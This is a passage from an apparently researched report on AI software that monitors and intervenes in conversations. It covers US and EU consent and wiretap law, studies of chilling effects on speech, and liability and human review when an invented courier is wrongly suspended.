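More jails are adopting such software. The sheriff's office in New Orleans plans to use AI to monitor prisoners' calls, according to WRNO's *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications* (2026). In *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers*, Stan (2026) reports on a LEO Technologies product that determines who is talking.

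*ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that ICE, the American immigration agency, asked suppliers about software to build voice profiles from millions of calls it had already recorded, including profiles of the people outside detention who answered. ICE told one potential contractor that it hadn't yet decided how long to keep them. Someone who stayed on the line after a recording notice years ago can't have agreed to this use of the recording.

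Some calls probably shouldn't be monitored even with a notice. The Legal Aid Society has sued over the surveillance of prisoners' calls to its legal helpline in New York, arguing in *LAS Suit* that the monitoring keeps prisoners and their lawyers from speaking honestly.

### People who never accepted the terms

Microphones pick up anyone nearby. If a courier calls a customer whose friend is talking in the same room, DoorDash's software may analyse the friend's voice too, even if the friend has never used the app. An operator can discard background speech, but its software has to process the sound first to identify that speech.

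Children often can't give valid consent. In the United States, online services aimed at children generally need a parent's permission to collect personal data from anyone under 13. In the EU, the age at which children can consent to such services themselves varies from 13 to 16. The operator of a voice referee may not find out that it needs a parent's permission until the system has already analysed the child's speech.

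A parent's consent also doesn't mean that the child agrees. Uber lets parents watch a livestream of their teenager's ride only if the driver opts in, but the teenager apparently can't refuse. Claims Journal's *Uber to Offer Optional Livestreams of Teen Rides to Parents and Guardians* (2026) reports that the teenager and the driver both get an alert when the parent is watching. A friend who shares the ride will also be on camera, and the friend's parents may not know.

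### One person's consent or everyone's

American federal law requires much less than the four conditions. Under the Wiretap Act, set out in the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), a company may generally intercept a conversation if one participant has consented beforehand. A courier's acceptance of DoorDash's terms may therefore be enough to make monitoring the customer lawful too. Consent doesn't make the interception lawful if the company is doing it to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong).

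The Act also lets communications providers monitor conversations when necessary to run the service or protect their own rights and property. But companies that provide voice calls to the public may not monitor them at random, except for quality checks. If a court decided that a game's voice chat counted as a public voice call service, a studio that monitored players at random would be safer relying on their consent.

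California and some other states have all-party consent laws, which require everyone in a conversation to agree before anyone records or intercepts it. *Eavesdropping by Algorithm*, a 2026 article in the New York Law Journal, lists four such states and "roughly two dozen" others with similar laws, but narrower counts total about a dozen.

In California, anyone who records a confidential conversation without everyone's consent can be fined up to $2,500 per violation or jailed for up to a year. However, the California Penal Code's *Section 632* (2024) doesn't treat a conversation as confidential if the participants can reasonably expect someone to overhear or record it. A clear announcement at the start of a call can therefore exempt the call from this rule, even if the participants haven't agreed to be recorded and have no alternative.

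### Tape recorder or eavesdropper?

Another part of the California Invasion of Privacy Act, section 631, prohibits outsiders from reading or listening to a communication in transit without everyone's consent. It doesn't apply to participants, so most lawsuits over AI on calls depend on whether the company that supplied the software counts as an outsider.

The dispute draws on two older cases. In one, a man recorded his own phone call with a tape recorder, and the court held that a participant in a call can't be eavesdropping on it. In the other, a woman asked a friend to listen on an extension while she spoke to her former husband. California's Supreme Court held that the friend had eavesdropped, because people have a right to control who hears their words first-hand.

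Some judges compare a software supplier to the tape recorder, treating it as part of the company that uses it as long as it doesn't exploit the data for itself. The judge in *Javier v. Assurance IQ, LLC* (Northern District of California, 2023) disagreed. Florentino Javier had filled in an online insurance form while another company's software recorded his keystrokes and clicks. The judge reasoned that the law punishes misuse of intercepted information separately, so a supplier can be eavesdropping even if it doesn't misuse what it records. The Supreme Court likewise hadn't asked what the friend on the phone extension did with the information.

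Under this "capability test", a supplier is an outsider if it could use the conversation for its own purposes, whether or not it does. Javier lost anyway because he sued too late. His case still matters for notices because the judge also held that people who knowingly give information to one company don't automatically agree to share it with a supplier they can't see.

The same dispute arose over live coaching in *Ambriz v. Google, LLC*. Misael Ambriz called the phone company Verizon and alleges that Google's software transcribed the conversation in real time and suggested replies to Verizon's representative. In 2024, a judge in the Northern District of California dismissed the claim because section 631 exempts phone companies and their agents, but let Ambriz amend it.

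In February 2025 the court let an amended complaint against Google proceed under the capability test, according to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025). Judges assume the alleged facts are true at that stage, so the ruling doesn't establish that Google broke the law. In an August 2026 brief, the plaintiffs argued that Google can't rely on consent obtained through its client companies' policies, according to MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026). In September, Google was still trying to get the third amended complaint dismissed, as MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026) reports.

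Two other federal judges in California adopted the capability test in 2025. One case involved software that takes pizza orders, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). The other, Valencia v. Invoca, is closer to refereeing because the software allegedly searched calls for phrases and detected customers' moods. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, warn that a standard recording notice may not be enough when another company analyses the call as it happens.

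### The 2026 rulings

Companies won three federal rulings in 2026, each for a different reason.

| Case | Disputed technology | Why the company won |
|---|---|---|
| Lisota v. Heartland Dental (January) | AI transcription and analysis of calls to dental clinics | Federal law exempts communications providers acting in the ordinary course of business |
| Guerra v. Papa John's (June) | Recording of calls to a pizza chain's call centre | The call centre's computers weren't the kinds of phone that section 632.7 lists |
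| Thele v. Google (July) | AI features in Gmail, Chat and Meet | The plaintiffs hadn't shown that they suffered concrete harm |

Lisota relied only on the federal Wiretap Act. Cahoy (2026), in *Use of AI Call Center Without Consent Not a Federal Wiretap Violation*, explains that the judge treated using the calls to improve the AI as at least incidental to the service. In California, a supplier's ability to use calls this way can help make it an eavesdropper. The same software could therefore comply with federal law and still expose its supplier to a claim in California.

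In 2021 California's Supreme Court held that section 632.7 prohibits even a participant from recording a mobile or cordless call without the other's consent, according to Akin Gump's *California Supreme Court Increases Privacy Protections for Covered Cellular Communications*. After the Guerra ruling, this protection may depend on whether the company answers on a landline or a computer, which the caller cannot know. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) says the ruling has "fundamentally shifted" the defence of call centres, but still advises them to play a clear recording notice. The ruling is one trial judge's reading of one section, and sections 631 and 632 still apply.

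*The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) argues that the capability test may fail in federal court because the mere ability to misuse data isn't a concrete injury. The Thele ruling supports this argument, though the plaintiffs have since amended their complaint. But the judge in Lisota accepted that secret listening was an injury. Plaintiffs can also sue in state courts, where the requirements can be looser.

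*The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a new case against Granola, a note-taking app that captures meetings from the user's computer without a visible bot. The complaint says users can choose whether to turn on a notice for the other participants. It also alleges that on some plans Granola uses anonymised meeting data by default to improve its models, and that people without an account can't opt out.

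A California bill introduced in 2025 would have weakened these rules by ending private lawsuits under sections 631 and 632 over data used for a "commercial business purpose". The version that passed in 2026 leaves both sections unchanged, according to Fenwick's *California Legislature Passes SB 690*.

None of these cases involved a referee between two users. A call centre is a party to its own calls, so it can at least argue that the supplier acts like its tape recorder. But DoorDash isn't a party to the call when a courier phones a customer. Its best defence in California is probably that both people accepted its terms, so the wording of those terms matters.

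In *Gutierrez v. Converse Inc* (2025), a non-precedential Ninth Circuit decision, a customer lost a claim over the shoe company Converse's website chat. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that her evidence showed at most that the chat's supplier could read her messages, not that it had read them in transit. A live referee would also struggle to use this defence, because software can't block a message before delivery without analysing it in transit.

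### Europe's two sets of rules

The EU protects communications and the personal data in them under separate laws. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires member states to prohibit anyone except the users from listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting communications without the consent of "the users concerned". The plural suggests that one speaker's consent isn't enough. National laws can make exceptions, such as to prevent crime or to record business calls as evidence of a transaction.

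Since the end of 2020, the directive has also covered internet calls and messaging apps. It may not cover every AI referee, because EU telecoms law excludes services in which conversation is only a minor, ancillary feature. The law gives chat in online games as a possible example. A courier's chat with a customer on DoorDash might be excluded too, since people use the app to order food. The directive also doesn't cover face-to-face conversation in a car.

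The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data in all these settings, including recordings and transcripts. A company needs one of six legal bases to process such data. One is consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give. The OECD's summary of Bolt's in-car recording in Poland reports privacy and legal concerns because passengers hadn't explicitly consented, but the recording could still have been lawful if another basis applied.

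Instead of asking for consent, an operator can rely on its "legitimate interests", such as protecting couriers from threats. It must show that the processing is necessary and that people's interests don't outweigh its own. People can then object, and the operator has to stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. But the operator still needs consent where the ePrivacy Directive requires it, so it could comply with the GDPR and still break the law by intercepting a call without consent.

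Consent is especially weak at work. European data protection authorities consider it unlikely that employees can freely refuse their employer, so employers usually need another legal basis. The authorities accept consent in exceptional cases where refusing has no bad consequences. A call centre might meet that standard if agents could turn off live coaching without their managers finding out. Even valid consent wouldn't lift the AI Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions from their voices.

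The European Court of Human Rights considered workplace chat in Bărbulescu v. Romania (2017). A company had monitored an engineer's messages, including some to his brother and his fiancée, and dismissed him for using the account privately. The court found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy. They should have checked whether the employer had warned him about the monitoring, how much it read, whether it had good reasons and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. An employer that scans every private message for signs of low morale would have trouble showing that no less intrusive method would work.

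For couriers and drivers, the EU directive on platform work also bars platforms from using automated systems to process personal data about workers' private conversations, including those with other workers and their representatives. A chat between two couriers about pay probably counts as private, though a courier's chat with a customer about a delivery may not, so an operator shouldn't assume it can referee both.

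### Can safety replace consent?

The best argument for monitoring without consent is that abusive people would refuse it. If a customer who threatens couriers could opt out, the courier would lose protection when they most need it. Safety measures in shared places, such as speed cameras, also don't usually require everyone's consent.

But most people on monitored calls aren't abusive. If one call in a thousand contains a threat, software has to analyse 999 harmless calls for each threatening one. So the operator should have to show three things:

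- **Necessity.** Nothing less intrusive would work about as well. A button that lets a courier end the call and cancel the order might be enough for ordinary rudeness, but it relies on the courier to recognise the danger and press it.
- **Proportion.** The amount of monitoring matches the danger. DiDi's 30-kilometre rule for Hitch at least attempted this, though it would have helped only if longer rides were riskier.
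- **No reuse.** The operator doesn't use the speech for other purposes, such as checking refund claims or appraising workers.

Critics can reply that operators will be too quick to decide their own monitoring is necessary. Passengers who objected to recording on Hitch told Chinese media that it could improve accountability but couldn't stop a crime, according to TechNode. Wang Jiying, a driver in Shanghai, told Sixth Tone that recording would deter verbal sexual harassment. Both could be right, but DiDi made recording compulsory after two alleged murders, and deterring harassment is a different benefit from preventing murder.

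An operator who defines safety loosely can also use it to justify almost any monitoring. Detecting a threat to a courier is a much narrower purpose than detecting when prisoners contemplate crimes, and counting how often someone says "please" in a drive-through has nothing to do with safety.

Safety doesn't justify secrecy either. A referee can still serve its purpose when people know about it, because the courier is spared abuse even if the customer stays polite only because of the notice. An operator that can't offer people a choice should at least tell them what its software is meant to detect and what happens after it flags something.

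### Designs that collect less

In late 2024, Google began adding a feature to its Pixel phones that can warn owners about scams during a call, such as when a caller claims to be from a bank and urges them to move money to a "safe" account. Google says the analysis happens on the phone and that no audio is stored or sent to its servers. The feature is off by default, doesn't monitor calls with saved contacts and plays beeps to let the caller know it is on.

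The owner of the phone has chosen to have the call analyzed, but an honest bank employee on the other end can only accept the analysis or hang up. If the phone wrongly warns of a scam, the customer may end the call, and without a recording the employee can't show what happened.

On-device analysis should still help under California law. If the supplier receives nothing, it can't use the conversation for its own purposes, and the software looks much more like a tape recorder. But an app that only captures the sound on the device, as Granola allegedly does, doesn't benefit in this way if the supplier can use the content afterwards.

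An operator could run a referee on users' phones. Roblox's voice classifier is small enough that a recent phone could probably run it. On the listener's phone, it could warn or disconnect without sending the operator anything, though the speaker wouldn't have chosen it. On the speaker's phone, an abusive speaker could try to disable it. If the phone reported flags to the operator, every false flag would send the operator someone's harmless words.

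Another option is for the company to listen only after someone files a report, as Epic does in Rocket League. This requires recording the conversation beforehand, so the other speaker is recorded whether or not anyone files a report, and doesn't decide whether the company hears the recording. Listening after a report is also too late to interrupt a threat. Uber's encrypted audio recordings have the same limits.

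An operator that needs live analysis could delete the audio as soon as the software has checked it. This prevents the operator from building an archive like the one ICE wants to search, but it doesn't make the listening consensual. The friend on the telephone extension was eavesdropping whether or not they recorded the call. The other speaker also can't check whether the operator has deleted the audio, or whether it has kept a transcript or a score.

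Deleting recordings immediately also destroys the evidence a wrongly flagged speaker would need to appeal. The operator could keep only flagged clips until the appeal deadline and let the speaker hear them. But those clips may contain the other person's voice, door code or reason for being home alone, so the operator would have to remove such details before playing the clips to someone it suspects of making threats.

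## Do people speak less freely when an AI is listening?

Telling people that software will analyse their conversation makes the monitoring more honest, but it may also make them guarded. A customer might not joke with a courier, and a call-centre agent might not grumble to a colleague about a shift. If they held back because of the referee, and the remarks would have broken no rule, the referee has had a chilling effect.

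The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defined the term "chilling effect" in 1978 for laws that deter people from constitutionally protected speech. He described how people who fear a penalty and don't know exactly what is forbidden also avoid saying things that are allowed. The same mechanism applies to companies.

A chilling effect is hard to measure because monitoring can also reduce talk in other ways. In a game's voice chat, some abusive players may go quiet, as intended, and groups of friends may move their conversations to an unmonitored app. If voice chat fell by 10 percent after a studio started monitoring it, that figure alone wouldn't show how much harmless conversation had been lost.

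### Evidence from surveillance

In June 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed how widely the US National Security Agency monitored people online. A 2016 study by Jonathon Penney compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles before and after the leak. The articles covered subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, which are legal to read about. Average monthly views were about 19 percent lower afterwards. Allowing for the existing trend, Penney estimated an immediate drop of over 30 percent.

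How long the drop lasted depends on whether the page on Hamas is counted, because its traffic soared during two conflicts in Gaza. With that page included, views kept rising after the drop, but from a lower level. Without it, views immediately dropped by just under 25 percent, and traffic went from growing by about 41,000 views a month to shrinking by about 26,000. Interest in terrorism may also have been unusually high just before the leak because of the Boston Marathon bombing in April.

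Elizabeth Stoycheff's 2016 experiment, described in Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media*, tested whether reminders of surveillance make people less willing to speak online. She showed 255 American adults an invented Facebook post about air strikes on Islamic State and asked how likely they were to comment on it, like it or share it. About half had first read reminders that the NSA monitors people online. The reminders didn't make people less willing to speak overall. They mainly affected people who thought such surveillance was justified, who held back more if they felt their opinion was in the minority.

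People seem to mind surveillance more than moderation. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment by Stoycheff with 540 Americans, in which notices about surveillance and notices about moderation both provoked bad feelings, but only the surveillance notice had a chilling effect. The paper also describes a study of over 7 million comments on German Facebook pages before and after a law against online hate speech took effect. That study found slightly more deletions but no other sign of self-censorship. A live referee both watches and moderates, so an honest notice has to mention the surveillance, which people seem to mind more.

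Surveys find larger effects, but Bedi (2021) objects in *The Myth of the Chilling Effect* that people tend to say yes when asked whether a rule would silence them. Instead of asking, he had 318 people write scathing reviews of a restaurant meal. Some could write what they liked, while others would lose their $2 fee if they broke a ban on ten particular words or on broad categories such as offensive language. Nobody in a pilot had used any of the banned language, so in theory the bans should have changed nothing.

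The broad ban made the reviews more positive in tone, but they contained about as many negative words as before and persuaded other readers just as well. Bedi concludes that a chilling effect alters style more than substance. However, his participants had to write at least 75 characters to get paid, so the experiment couldn't detect people who would rather have said nothing, as people in voice chat can always do.

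Festic and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 news articles on sensitive subjects over six weeks. The researchers randomized whether each article and its accompanying notification mentioned data collection. When data collection was mentioned, people's comfort with sharing an opinion online fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. People who got more articles that mentioned it weren't reliably less comfortable overall, but that comparison is weak because most people got a similar number.

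Penney's later survey of more than 1,200 Americans suggested that women and young people may be more easily silenced (*Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?*, Slate, 2017). The Swiss experiment found no evidence that surveillance affected women more than men, though women were less comfortable to begin with.

*Surveillance Silences the Informed* (Karpa, 2026) describes a survey of 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, some of whom were reminded that the government monitors people online. Those who got the reminder were about 3 percentage points more likely to refuse to answer political questions. The reminder had no effect on a harmless question about long working hours, so it didn't simply make people less cooperative.

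These studies resemble a refereed conversation only in part:

| Study | Supposed watcher | What it measured | Main difference from a private call or game chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penney, 2016 | US government | Articles read | Nobody is speaking |
| Stoycheff, 2016 | US government | Stated willingness to post | The post is public and hypothetical |
| Bedi | A researcher | Wording of reviews | Nobody replies, and silence isn't allowed |
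| Festic and colleagues | Companies and governments | Mostly stated comfort | Nobody is listening at that moment |
| Karpa | Kazakh government | Refusals to answer | The state can do far worse than mute someone |

A game or delivery app might therefore chill speech less than these governments do. But its software is actually listening to the conversation and may act within seconds, which is harder to forget than a news story about government spying.

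### Evidence from live conversations

The closest experiment is in Schlund and Zitek (2024), *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*. They put 157 students into group video calls to think up themes for a theme park, and told some that an AI was monitoring them and others that a research assistant was. The "AI" was an extra account in the call. After three minutes, each group was told it wasn't producing enough ideas, and the students then worked on a second task alone.

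Students who thought an AI was watching produced fewer ideas and criticised the monitoring more than students who thought a human was watching. A repeat with 117 students, in which the human and the supposed AI behaved more alike, gave the same result. But everyone in both experiments thought they were being watched, so the results don't show how either kind of monitoring compares with none. The students may also have produced fewer ideas because they were annoyed rather than afraid.

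Read AI, which sells meeting software, says that AI reduces self-censoring. It analysed 159,870 meetings and found that women contributed about 9 percent more than men when an AI note-taker was present, according to The Persistent's *When AI is Listening, Women Speak More*. The article contrasts this with other studies, in which women normally speak 25 percent less than men. Companies that buy such software may run their meetings differently anyway, so a fair comparison would need similar meetings without the note-taker. Speaking time also can't show what people decided not to mention.

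AI feedback can help quieter people speak more. In a lab study of 28 people, *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026) found that an AI agent that passed on feedback about a meeting made speaking times more balanced. A trial with 10 people at a consulting firm ran into organisational barriers. *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025) warns that AI can make participants feel better about meetings without changing how anyone behaves, so asking people how a meeting felt isn't a good substitute for measuring who spoke.

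It isn't clear whether people get used to being recorded. Fortune's *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (2026) describes employees who gossip after some colleagues have left a call, and the note-taker then emails everyone the transcript. Those employees had apparently stopped thinking about the software. But in *I, Robot?* (2025), a researcher who uses a communication aid logged their own speech for seven months and noticed growing self-censorship in the first two weeks. This is one person's diary, and someone studying their own speech is unusually aware of the recording.

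Surveys of workers don't establish whether people speak less freely when an AI is listening. Most of the 41 people who answered a company survey for *AutoMeet* (2025) would accept recorded meetings if the company deleted the recording after processing, though four said that recording inhibits open discussion. *Voice in the algorithmic era* surveyed 260 gig workers and found that those who felt more controlled by algorithms spoke up more about their work, apparently because they also thought the algorithms were fair. But workers who speak up may notice the algorithms more. Job insecurity also came up repeatedly in interviews with 22 workers.

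*It depends on where AI is used* (2026) found that gamers valued AI moderation for its speed and consistency but worried that it would misjudge them. By Schauer's account, that worry could make them hold back, but the study didn't measure how much they talked.

### Moving to another app

After the Snowden leak, traffic to the privacy-focused search engine DuckDuckGo rose sharply, according to a study that Festic and colleagues cite. Some people who stopped searching on Google may therefore have searched elsewhere.

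Gamers can switch just as easily, since many already talk on Discord, a separate chat service, while they play. For *Gaming Together on Discord*, Koung, Gui and Kou (2026) interviewed 16 American teenagers who do this. The paper describes a "platform gap" in which no single moderation system can monitor everything that happens across the game and Discord, so abuse can continue from one to the other. The study doesn't test whether monitoring drives players to Discord, and many go there because their friends do.

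Friends who move from a game's monitored chat to Discord can still talk to each other, but strangers on their team can no longer hear them. If sociable players leave and abusive ones stay, the monitored chat could become quieter and nastier. Couriers and customers have less reason to switch, because they would have to exchange phone numbers for a conversation that lasts a few minutes.

### Abuse silences people too

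A referee could also lead people to say more. Some players in Kowert's survey who had turned off voice chat to avoid abuse might turn it back on if there were less abuse. A woman who stays silent to avoid comments on her voice also leaves lawful things unsaid, and it makes little difference to her whether the cause is software or other players.

Olaizola Rosenblat writes that studios initially feared players would see ToxMod as an invasion of privacy and stop using voice chat, or even leave the game. But during the Call of Duty trial, player retention (usually the share of players who come back after a given time) was 28 percent higher where voice chat was moderated than where it wasn't. The case study doesn't say how Activision chose which lobbies to moderate. The trial ran only in North America, so if the comparison was with other regions, the two groups of players may have differed in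 ways besides moderation.

Even a reliable retention figure wouldn't measure how much players talk, because they can return with their microphones off. Suppose 500 of every 1,000 players would normally return and talk for 10 minutes each. If a referee raises the number who return to 640, but they talk for less than 7.8 minutes each, total talking time falls. The case study also doesn't report how much players talked before and after monitoring began.

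### Talking about pay and managers

A player who says the wrong thing may lose voice chat for a few days, but a worker may lose a job, or miss a promotion without learning why. Workers also have reasons to discuss things their employer would rather they didn't. In the United States, section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees' right to organise and to act together, which includes discussing wages, as Teachout (2026) notes in *NLRB Memo Signals Shift in Workplace Rule Enforcement*. The Act doesn't cover independent contractors, so it probably doesn't protect most couriers.

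Software that scans staff chat for discontent can expose union organisers even if it isn't designed to detect union activity. Union campaigns often start with complaints about pay or a manager, so the first people to organise tend to lower their team's morale score. In a team of eight, the manager can probably guess who they are.

Even a small drop in workers' willingness to talk can stop a campaign at this stage. Suppose news of a meeting has to pass through five workers. If each has a 90 percent chance of passing it on, the news gets through 59 percent of the time. If monitoring lowers each worker's chance to 80 percent, that falls to 33 percent.

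In a 2022 memo, Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, proposed a strict test for such monitoring. The board would presume that an employer had broken the law if its surveillance and management practices, taken together, would tend to keep a reasonable employee from protected activity, according to CHRO Association's *NLRB General Counsel Targets Electronic Monitoring*. The agency withdrew the memo in 2025.

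The NLRB's current general counsel, Crystal Carey, moved in the other direction in February 2026, when she told regional offices to bring fewer cases based only on the possibility that a workplace rule might chill protected speech. Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Legal Chief Calls for Lighter Policing of Workplace Rules* (2026) reports that she objected to cases with no evidence that a rule had harmed workers or that the employer had enforced it. Workers will struggle to provide evidence of a chilling effect because there is no record of the messages they decided not to send.

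In August Carey listed the precedents she wants the Board to overturn. They include *Stericycle*, a 2023 decision that made it easier to challenge workplace rules that could discourage employees from using their rights, according to CDF Labor Law's *GC Carey Issues Much-Anticipated NLRB Guidance* (2026). The Board has traditionally needed three votes to reverse a precedent, and a new appointment that month made three votes possible, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026). The law firm Jackson Lewis notes that the old precedents apply until the Board changes them. As of September 2026, employees could still lawfully discuss their pay, but an employer whose monitoring only made them nervous was less likely to face a case than a few years earlier.

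Employers can make monitoring less oppressive. In another experiment by Schlund and Zitek, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. They felt less loss of autonomy, and were less inclined to resist, when AI monitoring was meant to help them improve than when it was meant to evaluate them. Real call-centre workers would have to believe that the monitoring was there to help them, which is difficult if their supervisor can see the scores.

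### How to find out

A game studio could measure the chilling effect by randomly assigning groups of friends who play together to one of three sets: no referee, a referee that only observes, or a referee that also intervenes. It would have to tell players truthfully which set they were in. Comparing the set without a referee to the observe-only set would show how much being watched reduces talk. Comparing the observe-only set to the set with interventions would show whether interventions silence more people or encourage the targets of abuse to speak again. The studio would have to match players only with others in the same set to keep the sets separate.

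The main measure would be minutes of talk per player, counting anyone who leaves the game or turns off voice chat as zero. The studio can get this from microphone activity without recording what players say. Since violations seem to be rare in Call of Duty, nearly all of those minutes would be speech the rules allow. The studio would also need to ask a random sample of players how long they had talked in other apps, and run the trial for several months in case people get used to the referee.

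Measuring how long people talk wouldn't reveal much at work, where they may talk just as long but avoid certain subjects. An outside researcher could randomly assign teams to have their chat scanned or not, then ask staff anonymously whether they had discussed pay with a colleague in the past month, in person or through any app. Asking the same question about a harmless subject, such as holiday plans, would show whether staff had become quieter in general.

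If 30 percent of workers normally discuss pay in a given month, the trial would need about 3,500 workers in each group to reliably detect a fall to 27 percent, and more if teammates tend to behave alike. Few employers are that large, so the trial would probably need a software supplier with many clients.

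## Who answers for a wrong intervention?

Marta, an invented courier, phones a customer from a busy street and says, "I'll meet you downstairs." The operator's speech recognition transcribes this as "I'll beat you downstairs," so the referee ends the call and cancels the order. The customer, who heard nothing alarming, complains that the courier hung up and dinner never came. Two days later the software combines the flag with the complaint and suspends Marta's account for a week. She appeals, but a reviewer reads the file and upholds the suspension.

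The customer's complaint only describes what the software did, so it isn't independent evidence that the flag was right. An operator that treats the flag and the complaint as separate strikes counts one transcription error twice.

### Who could have stopped it

| Who | What they could have done | What they know |
|---|---|---|
| Software supplier | Tested the software on street noise, or passed on how unsure it was about "beat" | How the software arrived at the words and the score |
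| Operator | Required more than one flag before cancelling an order or suspending anyone | Which rule each flag triggered and what happened to the account |
| Reviewer | Listened to the call | Only what is in the file |
| Customer | Told support that nobody had threatened her, if support had asked | What Marta actually said |

The customer is the best witness, and one text message to her would probably have cleared Marta. That wouldn't always work, because a frightened customer may not want to accuse someone who knows her address.

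The operator should have to repair the damage. It decided what a single flag could lead to, and only it can reopen the account. The customer did nothing wrong unless she lied, and the reviewer may have had less than a minute to decide.

The supplier is harder to excuse, but Marta has no contract with it. New EU product liability rules cover software put on the market from 9 December 2026, but they compensate people for things like injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, not for lost wages alone. The operator may be able to recover its costs from the supplier under their contract, but Marta shouldn't have to wait while they argue about it.

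### Two ways to divide the work

As Activision described its Call of Duty system in 2023, software detects offences and Activision decides the penalties. Under that arrangement, Marta's call would have continued, and a moderator would have played the clip, heard "meet" and closed the case. But the call would also have continued if a courier really were threatening a customer.

At DoorDash, software can end the call and cancel the order before anyone has listened. People review severe or repeated offences afterwards, and Pereira lists suspension and permanent removal among the possible results. Marta would still have lost the call and the order at DoorDash, but a person would probably have looked at her case before she lost a week's work, which is better than what the invented operator did.

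Mild offences are a weak point in this design. If the software had mistaken Marta's words for an insult instead of a threat, perhaps nobody would have checked, and the error could have stayed on her record. After two more such errors, she would look like a repeat offender to the reviewer.

A sensible division of decisions between software and people depends on how long each decision can wait. Software has to end a dangerous call within seconds, because ending it later does little good. A suspension can usually wait an hour for a person to listen to the call. Cancelling an order falls in between, and an operator could pause the delivery for a couple of minutes while an agent listens to the clip.

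### When human review is only a formality

A reviewer who has to close 600 cases in an eight-hour shift gets 48 seconds for each. If Marta's call lasted a minute, the reviewer doesn't have time to play all of it. It is quicker to read the transcript, which contains the word "beat" and is shown next to a high threat score, and agree with the system.

More time wouldn't have helped the reviewer if the file contained no audio. The transcript repeats the mistake the reviewer is supposed to catch, so someone could study it for an hour and still uphold the suspension. With the right five seconds of sound, the same reviewer could have cleared Marta almost at once. In Olaizola Rosenblat's fictional scenario, the moderator gets both a recording and a transcript, as reviewers should.

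Operators can test whether review works by slipping in some cases where they already know the software was wrong and counting how many the reviewers reverse. If reviewers uphold most of them, the review is a formality. A high rate of agreement between reviewers and the software doesn't prove that review works, because if 900 of 1,000 flags are correct, a reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 90 percent of the time.

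Reviewers also need permission to disagree. One whose manager questions every reversal but never an approval will soon learn to approve.

### What the GDPR gives Marta

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone, if they affect someone legally or in a similarly serious way. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Even under those two exceptions, the person can give their own account, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

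A week without work is almost certainly serious enough for Article 22, though a dropped call probably isn't and one cancelled order may not be. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over accounts its systems automatically deactivated between 2018 and 2022 because of suspected fraud or low customer ratings. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, some of these deactivations were temporary, like Marta's. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

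Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first. But the ruling doesn't settle how good that review must be. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention", and Marta's operator could point out that a person did handle her appeal.

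That defence looks weak here, because the software had already suspended her. It would be more plausible if a reviewer had first glanced at the transcript and approved the suspension, but two rulings from 2023 would still help Marta. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human role in some of Uber's dismissals was little more than symbolic. The EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that an automatically produced score can itself be the decision if another company relies heavily on it. By that reasoning, a threat score that reviewers nearly always follow could count as an automated decision.

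Marta couldn't rely on a regulator to act quickly. The French drivers complained in 2020, the fine came six years later, and Uber has appealed it. A fine also goes to the state, so drivers who want their lost earnings have to claim them separately.

The European Commission wants to make automated decisions easier, which AK Europa opposes. According to the digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change to Article 22. Governments agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that three-way negotiations come next. Article 22 applies as it stands until a new law passes.

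### Better rights, in four countries

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), gives couriers and drivers much stronger rights. National governments had until 2 December 2026 to put it into law, and only four did so in time, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) named three of the four, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

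Workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has implemented it. Simet and Bacciarelli count Germany among eight countries that hadn't published a draft. If Marta works in Berlin, she therefore has to rely mostly on the GDPR. If she works in Milan, the operator has broken the rule that a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account.

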